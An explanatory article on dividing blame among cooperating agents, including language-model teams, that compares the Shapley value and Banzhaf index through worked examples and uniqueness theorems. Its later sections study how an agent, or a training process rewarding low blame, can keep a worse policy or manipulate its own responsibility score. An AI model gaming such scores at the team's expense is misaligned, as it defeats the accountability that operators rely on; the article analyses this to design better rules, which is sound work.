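# Blame attribution among cooperating AI agents: how the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index misalign incentives

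## What does it mean to divide blame among cooperating agents?

In the study of multi-agent systems, blame attribution means scoring each member of a team for its part in the team's shortfall. The members may be traffic-light controllers, robots, language models that pass text to one another, or a doctor working with an AI assistant. They share one goal and one measure of success, so the shortfall belongs first to the team, and any way of splitting it among the members needs a justification. Most tools for splitting it come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a group should share joint gains and losses.

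Suppose three language-model agents prepare a monthly sales report. A planner mistakenly chooses last year's source file. A worker adds up the column correctly but ignores the date in the header. A checker confirms the arithmetic and passes the report to a manager, who acts on the wrong number. How much of the failure belongs to each agent? The planner made the first mistake, but the checker would have caught it by comparing dates. The worker did what the planner asked, though the header showed the wrong year. Any one of the three could have prevented the failure alone, so each could be blamed in full, but each could also blame the other two for not preventing it.

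Teams of this kind are now common enough that the question matters in practice. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of language-model agents with separate roles for planning, execution and verification. It notes that when agents cooperate closely, one invented fact or misrouted message can spread through several rounds of exchange and cause further errors, until it is hard to see where they began. Searching the logs by hand for the agent at fault is slow and does not scale, and research on automating the search is growing fast.

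The question is older than these teams. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) formalised it for any team that makes a series of decisions under uncertainty. They defined the failure as the gap between the average performance the team could have achieved and the average performance it does achieve, given how its members behave.

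### The formal setting

The model is a multi-agent Markov decision process. At each moment, the world is in a state that contains everything relevant to what can happen next. Every agent sees the state, and they all choose their actions at the same time. The combined actions earn the team a reward, which is a single shared number, and move the world to a new state, possibly with an element of chance. An agent's policy gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state. The return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards, where discounting means that later rewards count for less.

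In symbols, a decision problem M has a set of states, n agents with a set of actions each, a reward R(s, a) for joint action a in state s, probabilities P(s, a, s′) of moving from s to s′, a discount factor γ and a distribution from which the starting state comes. The agents choose independently once they see the state, so a joint policy π is the product of the individual policies π₁, …, πₙ. Its return is

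J(π) = E[R(s₁, a₁) + γR(s₂, a₂) + γ²R(s₃, a₃) + …].

Write πᵇ for the behaviour policy, the joint policy that the team actually followed. The inefficiency of the team is

Δ = max J(π) − J(πᵇ),

with the maximum over all joint policies. For a group S of agents there is a marginal inefficiency,

Δ_S = max J(π_S, πᵇ_rest) − J(πᵇ),

where the maximum runs only over what the members of S might do, and everyone outside S keeps to the behaviour policy. For the whole team Δ_S equals Δ, and for the empty group it is zero. A blame attribution rule takes M and πᵇ and returns a non-negative score for each agent.

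Δ_S holds the other agents' behavior fixed, which matters because the best thing for S to do beside faulty colleagues may differ from what it would do in a perfect team. For example, a checker that rereads every page twice is useful if the worker is sloppy but wastes time if the worker makes no mistakes, so Δ_S measures the checker's behavior given the worker it actually had.

### A team of two in numbers

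For example, a writer and a checker form a team that acts only once, and each can be careless or careful. The team earns the following reward.

| Writer | Checker | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| careless | careless | 0 |
| careful | careless | 8 |
| careless | careful | 6 |
| careful | careful | 10 |

The writer and the checker were both careless, so J(πᵇ) is 0. The team could have earned at most 10, so Δ is 10. Correcting only the writer would have earned the team 8, correcting only the checker 6, and correcting both 10. A blame rule has to turn these marginal inefficiencies into a score for each agent.

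The writer should presumably get more of the blame than the checker, but we can't tell from the numbers how much more. The two solo gains add up to 14, although the team lost only 10, because a careful checker finds many of the errors that a careful writer would never have made. If the report were instead worth 10 when both agents are careful and nothing otherwise, the inefficiency would still be 10, but neither agent could have improved the result alone. Both solo gains would then be zero, and adding them up would account for none of the loss.

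Such patterns are not limited to small examples. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that almost any set of numbers assigned to the groups in a team can be the marginal inefficiencies of some decision problem. The only conditions are that the empty group gets zero and a larger group never gets less than a smaller group inside it. The second condition holds in every team because the added members could always go on as before. The proof builds a one-step team much like the one above. All agents start with action 0, and the reward when exactly the members of S switch to action 1 is the number chosen for S. So for any rule that depends only on the Δ_S, a one-step team can display every difficulty that a long sequence can. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index are both such rules, since each is a weighted average of what an agent adds to the groups it might join.

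### What sequences add

The Δ_S are harder to calculate and interpret when agents act over time. An early action changes the states that later agents will face and what they can still do. *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, 2023) gives the example of traffic lights with one controlling agent at each crossing. The system fails when a driver waits longer than an agreed limit. The agent at that crossing may have scheduled its lights badly, or earlier mistakes at other crossings may have left it no way to avoid the queue. In the second case, the location of the failure is weak evidence of who caused it.

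An early error does no harm if a later agent reliably repairs it, so the harm from the planner's mistake in the sales report depends on the checker's policy. The planner's conduct alone is therefore not enough to determine how much blame it deserves.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) measures this entanglement in a simulated sepsis patient whom a clinician and an AI assistant treat together, without success. At the tenth step, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. Had the clinician overridden it and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated likelihood of 82%.Blaming whoever made the decision for that whole effect would overlook the later decisions it depended on, some of them the AI's. The decomposition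 traces 45.6% of the effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the remaining 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. This split rests on assumptions about the underlying causal model, because observed data alone do not determine what would have happened otherwise. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which treats the same kind of effect, concludes that an audit that computes only an action's effect on the outcome misses how far that effect depended on the responses of others.

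The expected-return approach avoids part of this problem. Because Δ_S compares whole policies, J already includes every later response, and nobody has to trace the paths by which an action caused harm. The drawback is that a blame score does not show how the failure came about.

### Blame, credit and responsibility

Blame attribution is related to credit assignment, a long-standing problem in reinforcement learning. When a team earns a reward, each agent's learning algorithm needs a signal of which actions helped. A good signal makes the team learn well, and it may treat an agent unfairly as long as the agent improves. Triantafyllou and colleagues distinguish their question from credit assignment because they aim to evaluate what each agent contributed to the team's inefficiency, ideally in a way that is fair and that people can interpret.

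In practice, the same formulas serve both to divide blame and to train agents. *Who Deserves the Reward? (2026)* uses an approximate Shapley value as a training reward for agents in a team, which it estimates by masking one agent out of a completed run. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame? (2025)* aims to turn attribution scores into training signals for groups of language models. When developers train agents on blame scores, the agents may learn to follow any bad incentives the scores contain.

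A degree of responsibility is different again, because it concerns one particular event. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) start from a single course of events and an outcome within it, such as a lost card game. They identify which actions were actual causes of the outcome and give each agent a number between 0 and 1 according to its part in those causes. The numbers need not add up to 1. Blame for inefficiency, by contrast, is measured in lost return, so there is a definite total to divide, and it matters whether a rule assigns less or more than that total.

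Under other accounts of responsibility, an agent is either responsible or not. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms (2025)*, an agent is responsible for an outcome if one of its available actions would have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. The motivating case is a crash in which a driver slowed down at a crossing and a lorry hit his car from behind, breaking his neck. In the paper's model, braking leads to a collision whatever the lorry driver does. By this test, the car driver is responsible because he could have prevented the collision by driving on, and the lorry driver is not responsible.

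Many readers will find that verdict harsh, and outcome-based blame can be harsh in the same way. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at an intersection. One ran a stop sign but could have done nothing else to avoid the accident. The other kept to the speed limit but would very probably have avoided the collision by exceeding it. Judged by consequences, the law-abiding driver deserves more blame. The researchers accept this in their 2021 paper and offer their approach as a complement to judgement by rules and duties. "Blame" is therefore a technical term here that identifies where the outcome could have been improved and implies nothing about who broke a rule or meant harm.

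### Judging policies and judging events

Triantafyllou calls responsibility forward-looking when it concerns what a system can be expected to do, and backward-looking when it concerns one course of events that actually happened. Blame for inefficiency is forward-looking, even if an evaluator works it out after watching the team for months, because it measures an average over everything that could happen under the team's policies.

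Blame for inefficiency and blame for a particular failure can differ completely. If even the best possible team fails once in a hundred runs, a team that follows the best policy will still sometimes fail. Its Δ is zero and nobody deserves any blame, although an investigator may well find some action in the log of a failed run that would have saved it. Conversely, a team whose checker never checks is inefficient all month, even if the planner happens to choose well and no bad report appears.

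Most research on failures of language-model teams examines the log of a single run after the fact. *DCFA (2026)* looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant (2026)* looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. In the sales report example, the first definition picks out the planner. The second seems to pick out the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker approved the report. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* concedes that several steps in one run may qualify as decisive, and takes the earliest by convention. Such a convention assigns all the blame to one agent, whereas a blame rule would have to specify each agent's share.

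*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) falls in between, since it fixes a type of event but calculates with policies and probabilities. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. If it had braked, the first car would have stopped with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4, and one car stopping is enough to prevent the crash. If both had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.12, which leaves 0.88 to divide. The Shapley value gives 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second, because the first had the better chance of stopping. If the return is minus the probability of a crash, 0.88 is Δ. The solo gains, 0.8 and 0.4, again add up to more than the loss.

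### Choosing a policy with the score in view

The discussion so far treats the agents' behaviour as given, but an agent that expects a blame score, and has some reason to want a low one, may choose its policy partly for its effect on the score. Cooperating agents can manipulate blame in this sense without deceiving anyone, attacking a teammate or tampering with the evidence. Mu and Najib model agents that each weigh their expected reward against the responsibility they would bear, and compute equilibria in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. An agent doesn't have to reason about blame at all, since a training process that rewards low scores can arrive at the same policies.

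Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) discuss an agent's "ability to manipulate its own degree of responsibility". They give the example of an assassin who can reach the victim's water twice before dinner. He poisons it at the first opportunity and the victim dies. Chockler and Halpern's established measure of responsibility depends on how many actions would have to change for the victim to live. If the assassin's policy was to poison the water only at the first opportunity, one change is enough, and his degree of responsibility is 1. If he would also have used the second opportunity had the water still been clean, two changes are needed, and the degree falls to 1/2. The act and the death are the same in both cases, but the more determined assassin is assigned less responsibility. The paper's proposed measures assign a degree of 1 in both cases.

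When an agent in a cooperating team tries to lower its blame score, this is harmless, and even useful, as long as the surest way to do so is to adopt a policy that helps the team. But if a policy that is better for the team can raise the agent's score, the agent has a reason to keep the worse one.

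## How do the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index turn a team's failure into individual blame?

Whether a blame rule gives an agent a reason to keep a worse policy depends on how the rule calculates its scores. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which were not originally rules for blame, use the same formula with different weights.

### Origins in economics and voting

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 as a way to divide what several players earn together among the players. In the games he studied, every possible group of players can secure some joint amount. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the value as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in the game. Shapley listed conditions that a reasonable division should meet and, according to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, proved that only one value meets them all in games where two separate groups never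 lose by joining forces.

John Banzhaf defined the Banzhaf index in a 1965 law review article on weighted voting, in which members of a council cast different numbers of votes. He used it to show that the Nassau County Board of Supervisors had an unfair voting system, according to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*, a textbook bibliography. A member's number of votes can be a poor guide to the member's power. Suppose three members hold 49, 49 and 2 votes and a motion needs 51. Any two of them can pass it, so the member with 2 votes has as much power as either of the others. Banzhaf's principle is that voting power comes from the ability to change the outcome, as the university page *Banzhaf Power Index* explains. He later analysed American presidential elections in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968).

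*Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* explains that the Banzhaf index depends on the number of ways in which a voter can swing the result. The Shapley-Shubik index, which is the Shapley value applied to voting, depends instead on the order in which voters declare support for a motion, and credits the voter whose support decides it.

### One formula, two sets of weights

To apply either measure to blame, Triantafyllou and colleagues put the marginal inefficiency Δ_S in place of the amount that a group can secure. Agent i's blame is then

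βᵢ = Σ w_S · (Δ_{S∪i} − Δ_S),

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i, including the empty group. The difference in brackets is i's marginal contribution to S, the extra return that the team would gain if i switched policy together with S. The weights for a team of n agents are

- Shapley: w_S = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!
- Banzhaf: w_S = 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Here |S| is the number of agents in S, and k! is the number of ways to put k things in order.

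The Shapley weights come from correcting the agents one at a time, in a random order, until the whole team follows its best policy, and blaming each agent for the return that its correction adds. Exactly the members of S precede agent i in |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of the n! possible orders, since the agents before i can come in any order and so can the agents after it. Dividing this count by n! gives w_S, which is therefore the probability that exactly the members of S precede i. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which uses the Shapley value to measure how responsible database entries are for the answer to a query, obtains the formula by grouping the orders in the same way.

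The Banzhaf index gives equal weight to each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible groups of agents other than i, as if a separate fair coin toss decided whether each of those agents was corrected. Agent i's blame is the average gain, over these groups, from correcting i as well.

With two agents, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index agree, because both give every group weight 1/2. In the example of the careless writer and checker, correcting the writer alone gains 8, correcting the checker alone gains 6, and correcting both gains 10. The writer's blame is therefore ½ · 8 + ½ · (10 − 6) = 6, and the checker's is ½ · 6 + ½ · (10 − 8) = 4.

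In larger teams, the two methods' weights differ. In the Shapley value's random orders, i is equally likely to come in any position, so each possible size of group S gets the same total weight. The Banzhaf index's coin tosses mostly produce groups of about half the other agents. In a team of eleven, the empty group has a weight of 1/11 under the Shapley value and 1/1,024 under the Banzhaf index. An agent whose correction helps only when nobody else changes would therefore get almost no Banzhaf blame.

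### A failure that needs two repairs

Suppose agent A fetches the data for a report, and agents B and C each write a draft from it without seeing the other's. A manager uses a sound draft if there is one. All three agents are careless, and the team loses 12. If only A is corrected, the data is right but both drafts are still bad. If B, C or both are corrected without A, they write careful drafts from the wrong data. The team recovers the 12 only if A and at least one of B and C are corrected, so Δ_S is 12 for the groups {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, and 0 for all others.

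The marginal contributions follow by subtraction:

| Group S | Adding A | Adding B | Adding C | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| A | – | 12 | 12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B | 12 | – | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| C | 12 | 0 | – | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| A and B | – | – | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| A and C | – | 0 | – | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| B and C | 12 | – | – | 1/3 | 1/4 |

A's Shapley blame is 12/6 + 12/6 + 12/3 = 8. B adds something only to the group {A}, so its blame is 12/6 = 2, and C's is also 2 for the same reason. Going through the six orders of correction leads to the same values. A completes the repair in the four orders where it does not come first, B completes it in the order A, B, C, and C completes it in the order A, C, B.

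Under the Banzhaf index, A gets (12 + 12 + 12)/4 = 9, while B and C get 12/4 = 3 each. Both rules put most of the blame on A, as they should, because every repair needs A, while B and C can replace each other. But the Banzhaf scores add up to 15, although the team lost only 12, because the coin tosses don't make the scores sum to Δ.

### How the two measures came to be used for blame

The example also shows what researchers hoped to gain from the Shapley value. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which was 1/2 for the more determined assassin, is also 1/2 for all three agents here, since each needs one other agent to change as well. They get the same score even though A belongs to every repair and B to only some. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes that the degree accounts for how small a set of changes is needed, but not for how many such sets there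 are. According to the survey, this observation led to active research that bases responsibility on the Shapley value.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, turned to the Shapley value after starting with a definition that could assign almost no blame to anyone. Suppose a hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects ten others to overfish anyway, so he believes his own restraint would make almost no difference. Any measure of blame based on what a fisherman could have changed alone therefore gives each of them almost none.

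They first assign blame to every group of agents, based on how much less likely its members could have made the outcome by coordinating and how costly that would have been. Each possible course of coordination gets a score of δ · (N − c)/N, where δ is the fall in the probability of the outcome, c is the extra cost, and N is a number that sets how heavily costs count. The group's blame is its highest score. They then use the Shapley value to divide the whole team's blame among its members.

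An individual's blame can rise while the group's total falls. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven rejects a bill that needed four votes. One member who voted no believes that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that each person who joined in applying social pressure would have raised that chance by five percentage points. Given these beliefs, the committee's blame is about 0.390 and her own is about 0.073. If she thinks each person adds only three points, the committee's blame falls to about 0.317, since it could have done less to change the result, but hers rises to about 0.079. They explain that when the group has few effective alternatives, a particular member's action can matter more.

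Their model allows each agent a single action. They mention that Ferey and Dehez (2016) had applied the Shapley value to court cases in which the damage done by one act depends on earlier acts, and had found that the results fit some existing case law well.

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, extended the approach to games with many moves. They give a group the value 1 if it has a joint strategy that prevents an outcome whatever everyone else does, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value then turns these numbers into individual shares. In one of their cases, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a gun that is already loaded. To save him, guard 3 must hold fire and either guard 1 or guard 2 must refuse to take part. The report example has the same structure, with A in the role of guard 3. Guard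 3 gets 2/3 of the responsibility and the other two get 1/6 each, which matches the 8, 2 and 2 out of 12 in the report example.

A group of guards must succeed against anything the people outside it might do, whereas Δ_S is calculated with those outside the group following their actual policies. Baier and colleagues also define a causal form of responsibility that fixes the others' strategies in this way, but for one course of events rather than an average over many.

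This literature uses the Banzhaf index less than the Shapley value. Friedenberg and Halpern say they were partly inspired by a measure from Datta and colleagues (2015) of how much a feature such as gender influences an automated classification. That measure is roughly the probability that changing the feature would change the classification, which is close to Banzhaf's idea of a swing. Friedenberg and Halpern did not adopt it, partly because it would again give each fisherman a low score. Later work on responsibility has mostly kept to the Shapley value. Mu and Najib, for example, cite a version for games that model what each player knows.

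### Six properties of a blame rule

Triantafyllou and colleagues judge blame rules by formal properties, many taken from game theory. Two concern the total blame. A rule is valid if β₁ + … + βₙ never exceeds Δ, and efficient if the sum always equals Δ. The Shapley scores in the report example, 8 + 2 + 2 = 12, meet both conditions, and the Banzhaf scores meet neither. The Shapley value is efficient in every problem because any order of correction starts with a gain of zero and ends with a gain of Δ. The agents' charges therefore add up to Δ in each order, and so do their average charges across all orders.

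Validity is a weak requirement, since a rule that gives everyone zero blame satisfies it. Such a rule explains nothing about the failure, so Triantafyllou and colleagues measure a rule's explanatory power by the amount of blame it assigns. Under joint and several liability, an injured party can recover the full damages from any one of several defendants, which seems to violate even validity. Friedenberg and Halpern think that courts do this for reasons other than the degree of blame, and point out that the defendant who pays can try to recover some of the money from the others.

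Symmetry requires that βᵢ = βⱼ whenever Δ_{S∪i} = Δ_{S∪j} for every group S that contains neither agent. B and C meet this condition because correcting either one gains nothing alone and 12 together with A, so both rules give them equal scores. A and B don't meet it, since A and C can repair the report together but B and C can't.

Invariance requires that an agent get zero blame if correcting it would change nothing for any group. The report team has no such agent, because even B matters once A does its job. Suppose the team also has an agent D that chooses the font, and the manager doesn't care about fonts. Both rules give D zero blame, and the scores of A, B and C stay the same.

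Contribution monotonicity means that if an agent's marginal contribution to every group is at least as large in one decision problem as in another, its blame is at least as large too. An agent whose marginal contributions are the same in two problems therefore gets the same blame in both. Suppose C's draft could not be fixed, so that only correcting both A and B would help. B's marginal contribution to the group {A, C} is then 12 instead of 0, and its contributions to all other groups stay the same. B's blame rises from 2 to 6 under the Shapley value and from 3 to 6 under the Banzhaf index, as the property permits. Correcting A and C without B no longer helps, so A's blame drops to 6 under both rules.

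Rationality requires that the members of every group S together get no more blame than Δ_S. Both rules violate this in the report example. Correcting B alone repairs nothing, so Δ_B is zero, yet B gets a score of 2 or 3, depending on the rule. The excess is larger for A, which gets 8 or 9 even though Δ_A is also zero.

B might reasonably object that being careful would not have saved the report. But none of the three agents could have saved it alone, so if this excused B, it would excuse all of them. All scores would then be zero, leaving the entire loss of 12 unexplained. The fishermen have the same kind of excuse. Friedenberg and Halpern argue that a small group of fishermen who could not have saved the lake should have little blame as a group, even when their individual shares of the community's blame add up to more.

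Rationality makes more sense in its original setting, cooperative game theory, where it and efficiency together define a standard concept called the core. When several towns share the cost of a water system, a group of towns that would pay less by building its own has a reason to leave. An agent in a failed team can't escape its share of the failure by leaving afterward, so this argument for rationality doesn't directly apply to blame.

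### Young's uniqueness theorem

In 1985 Peyton Young proved that efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, a condition like contribution monotonicity, together determine the Shapley value. The usual conditions had included additivity, which requires a player's share in two games combined to equal the sum of its shares in each. Additivity is hard to justify for blame. Strong monotonicity is easier to justify, because an agent should get more blame the more its correction would have contributed.

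Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that, in multi-agent Markov decision processes, the Shapley value is the only blame attribution rule that has efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity together. Young's theorem for cooperative games in general was not enough, because marginal inefficiencies never fall when a group grows and so produce only monotone games. A uniqueness result for one class of games can fail for a smaller class, because contribution monotonicity rules out fewer alternatives when there are fewer games to compare. The proof therefore relies on a later version of Young's theorem for monotone games. One-step teams can produce every monotone game, so all the comparisons that the theorem needs are available.

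We can derive the scores in the report example from the three properties, without the formula. To do so, we need two other teams, X and Y, with the following marginal inefficiencies.

| Group | Report team | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| A and B | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| A and C | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| B and C | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| A, B and C | 12 | 12 | 24 |

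In team Y, the three agents are interchangeable and the whole loss is 24. By symmetry and efficiency, each gets 8.

C's marginal contributions in team Y are 12 to the empty group, 12 to A, 12 to B, and 0 to A and B together. They are the same in team X, so contribution monotonicity fixes C's blame there at 8 as well. The loss in team X is 12, which leaves 4 for A and B. A and B are interchangeable in team X, so they get 2 each.

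B's marginal contributions in team X are 12 to A and 0 to every other group, as in the report team, so B's blame in the report team must be 2. C also gets 2 by symmetry, and efficiency leaves 8 for A. The Banzhaf index also satisfies symmetry and contribution monotonicity, but the argument fails for it at the first step because it gives each member of team Y a score of 9, a total of 27 for a loss of 24.

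Baier and colleagues describe a road accident that parallels the case of Team X. Three victims need first aid and four bystanders arrive, each of whom can help one victim. Only the first helps, but the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third bystander's help would therefore have been enough to save everyone, whereas without it both the second and fourth would have had to help. The third bears 2/3 of the causal responsibility, partly for failing to set an example, and the second and fourth bear 1/6 each.

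### Why the Shapley value became the default

Given Young's theorem, anyone who prefers a rule other than the Shapley value must justify giving up full attribution of the loss, equal treatment of interchangeable agents, or the link between blame and marginal contributions. Friedenberg and Halpern adopt the Shapley value on these grounds. Baier and colleagues say they chose it "for its familiarity and its canonicity".

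But the theorem proves only that the three properties lead to the Shapley value, not that they are desirable. The philosopher David Cooper, whom Friedenberg and Halpern cite, compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the way its ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a definite portion of it. If some failures are like that, part of the blame belongs to the team and to none of its members, so there is no reason to insist on efficiency. The three properties also don't determine whether an agent that improves its own policy will get less blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single ranking of the properties suits every blame problem.

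### The cost of computing the scores

Both rules require Δ_S for every group, and a team of n agents has 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one. Ten agents form 1,024 groups, and twenty form more than a million. For each non-empty group, an evaluator has to find the best joint policy while holding everyone else's policy fixed. The evaluator can treat the group as one agent whose actions are all the combinations of its members' actions, but the number of combinations also grows exponentially with the size of the group. Twenty agents with two actions each have over a million joint actions in every state.

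In the experiments of Triantafyllou and colleagues, neither problem was serious. On a laptop, calculating the exact Shapley value took about half a second for two agents on a grid of 64 cells, and about two seconds for four agents in a problem with 66 states. If each group took the same time to evaluate, twenty agents would take about a day and a half and thirty agents more than four years, even if the number of joint actions did not grow. The researchers call scaling to more agents and richer environments one of the most important steps towards wider use. Baier and colleagues face the same difficulty with their simpler yes-or-no values. They can decide in polynomial time whether a given group is responsible, but they show that calculating the individual shares is in #P, a class of counting problems that includes many with no known fast solution.

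Sampling reduces the number of groups an evaluator must consider. The evaluator can draw orders of correction at random and average an agent's marginal contributions. These always lie between 0 and Δ, so 10,000 random orders give a standard error of at most 0.5% of Δ, however large the team. The evaluator can estimate the Banzhaf index in the same way, using coin tosses to choose the groups. But each sampled marginal contribution still requires finding the best policies of two groups, and sampling doesn't make that easier.

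## Why can an agent do better and receive more Shapley blame?

Efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity together determine the Shapley value, but none of them involves comparing two policies that one agent might follow with the same teammates. An agent that expects a blame score has to make that comparison. Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced a property for this comparison, performance monotonicity, and showed that neither the Shapley value nor the Banzhaf index satisfies it.

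### Performance monotonicity

Let πᵢ and πᵢ′ be two policies for agent i, and let π_rest be the policies of everyone else, which stay the same. If βᵢ is i's blame under the first policy and βᵢ′ its blame under the second, performance monotonicity requires that

βᵢ′ ≤ βᵢ whenever J(πᵢ′, π_rest) ≥ J(πᵢ, π_rest).

An agent must never get more blame for a policy that earns its team an equal or higher return. If two policies earn the same return, the agent must get the same blame for both, because neither can bring more blame than the other. So, given its teammates, an agent's policy can affect its blame only through the team's return.

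The property is otherwise weak. It does not require blame to fall when the return rises, so a rule that gives everyone zero blame satisfies it. It also does not restrict how the teammates' scores change.

Triantafyllou and colleagues describe accountability as requiring those who act to justify their decisions and face consequences for them. They want blame to serve justice and also to give decision makers a reason to adopt policies that reduce the team's inefficiency. Organisations that deploy agents need some way to assign responsibility anyway. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a governance framework, lists attribution as one of four practices that these systems strain, and defines it as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it. A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts.

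When a blame score has consequences, it influences which policies are kept. A supplier that pays damages in proportion to its agent's blame will prefer whichever of two versions of the agent gets the lower score. Something similar happens if, as Triantafyllou suggests, a designer with limited resources works first on the agents with the highest degrees of responsibility. An operator who can run both versions with the same teammates could compare the team's returns and ignore the blame. The property matters when whoever chooses the policy is held accountable for the score and not for the return.

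### A safe action that raises the agent's blame

The 2021 paper contains a small game in which the Shapley value fails this test. Two agents each act once, choosing 0, 1 or 2. The team's reward is as follows.

| | Teammate plays 0 | Teammate plays 1 | Teammate plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

An agent that chooses action 1, the safe action, guarantees the team 0.9 but prevents it from earning more. The teammate plays action 0 throughout, and agent 1 switches from action 0 to action 1.

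| | Agent 1 plays 0 | Agent 1 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Return J(πᵇ) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Inefficiency Δ | 2 | 1.1 |
| Gain from correcting agent 1 alone | 2 | 1.1 |
| Gain from correcting the teammate alone | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley blame of agent 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Shapley blame of the teammate | 1 | 0 |

While agent 1 plays 0, either agent could eliminate the whole loss of 2 by switching to 2. Their positions are interchangeable, so each gets a blame of 1. When agent 1 plays 1, the teammate's action makes no difference. Only agent 1 could bring the reward up to 2, so it gets all the blame for the remaining loss of 1.1. The team's loss has fallen by 0.9, but agent 1's blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 because it now bears the whole loss instead of half.

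These scores follow from symmetry, efficiency and invariance alone. In the first case, symmetry and efficiency give each agent 1. In the second, invariance gives the teammate 0 and efficiency leaves 1.1 for agent 1. Any other rule with these properties therefore fails the test too, which is how Triantafyllou and colleagues prove a general impossibility theorem.

Contribution monotonicity doesn't prevent this because it applies only when none of an agent's marginal contributions to the possible groups fall, or none rise. When agent 1 changes from 0 to 1, its contribution to the empty group falls from 2 to 1.1, because there is less left to gain, but its contribution to the group that contains only the teammate rises from 0 to 1.1, because correcting the teammate is no longer enough on its own.

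In this game, an agent that can find the best policy has an incentive to adopt it, because action 2 would earn the team 2 and reduce everyone's blame to zero. The bad incentive affects an agent that can improve only partway, perhaps because it lacks the skill for action 2 or learns in small steps. If agent 1 plays 1 with probability p and otherwise plays 0, the team's return is 0.9p and agent 1's Shapley blame is 1 + 0.1p. Raising p increases both the team's return and agent 1's blame, so a training process that lowers blame by adjusting p would end at p = 0, where the team earns nothing.

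### What an agent with a Shapley score maximises

Separating the parts of the blame formula that agent i's policy affects from those it doesn't shows how general the problem is. In βᵢ = Σ w_S · (Δ_{S∪i} − Δ_S), each Δ is a return minus J(πᵇ), so J(πᵇ) cancels. This leaves, for each S, the return after correcting S and i together minus the return after correcting S alone.

The first of these returns doesn't depend on i's policy, because the correction replaces that policy. In the second, i is outside the corrected group and continues as before. Write V_S(πᵢ) for this second return, that is, the most that the members of S could earn for the team if i follows πᵢ and everyone else keeps to the behaviour policy. Then

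βᵢ = Cᵢ − Σ w_S · V_S(πᵢ),

where Cᵢ is a constant as far as i is concerned. The weights w_S add up to 1 under both rules, so the sum is a weighted average. An agent that minimises its blame therefore maximises the average return that its policy would earn beside teammates of whom a random group S has been replaced by better versions of themselves.

The team's actual return appears in this average only once, in the term for the empty group, which has weight 1/n under the Shapley value and 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ under the Banzhaf index. All the other terms describe hypothetical teams. The term in which i's teammates are perfect, because everyone except i has been corrected, has the same weight as the term with i's actual teammates.

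In the safe-action game, each weight is 1/2 and C₁ is 2. Action 0 earns 0 with the actual teammate and 2 with a corrected one, an average of 1, so agent 1's blame is 2 − 1 = 1. Action 1 earns 0.9 with either teammate, so the blame is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. Agent 1 receives less blame for action 0, even though that action earns less with the actual teammate, because the average also counts the 2 it would have earned with a corrected one.

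The corrected members of S adapt to agent i's actual policy, including its mistakes. Agent i can therefore raise V_S by leaving errors that a capable colleague could fix, as in the safe-action game, or by starting something that only a capable colleague could finish.

An agent's blame cannot rise if its new policy does at least as well as the old one alongside every group of corrected teammates. Any improvement meets this condition when the agents work on separate tasks and the return is the sum of their results. If an agent gains 3 on its own task, each term in the Shapley average falls by 3, so its blame also falls by 3. An agent can do better and receive more blame only if the agents interact in such a way that a policy that suits the present team would suit a better team less well.

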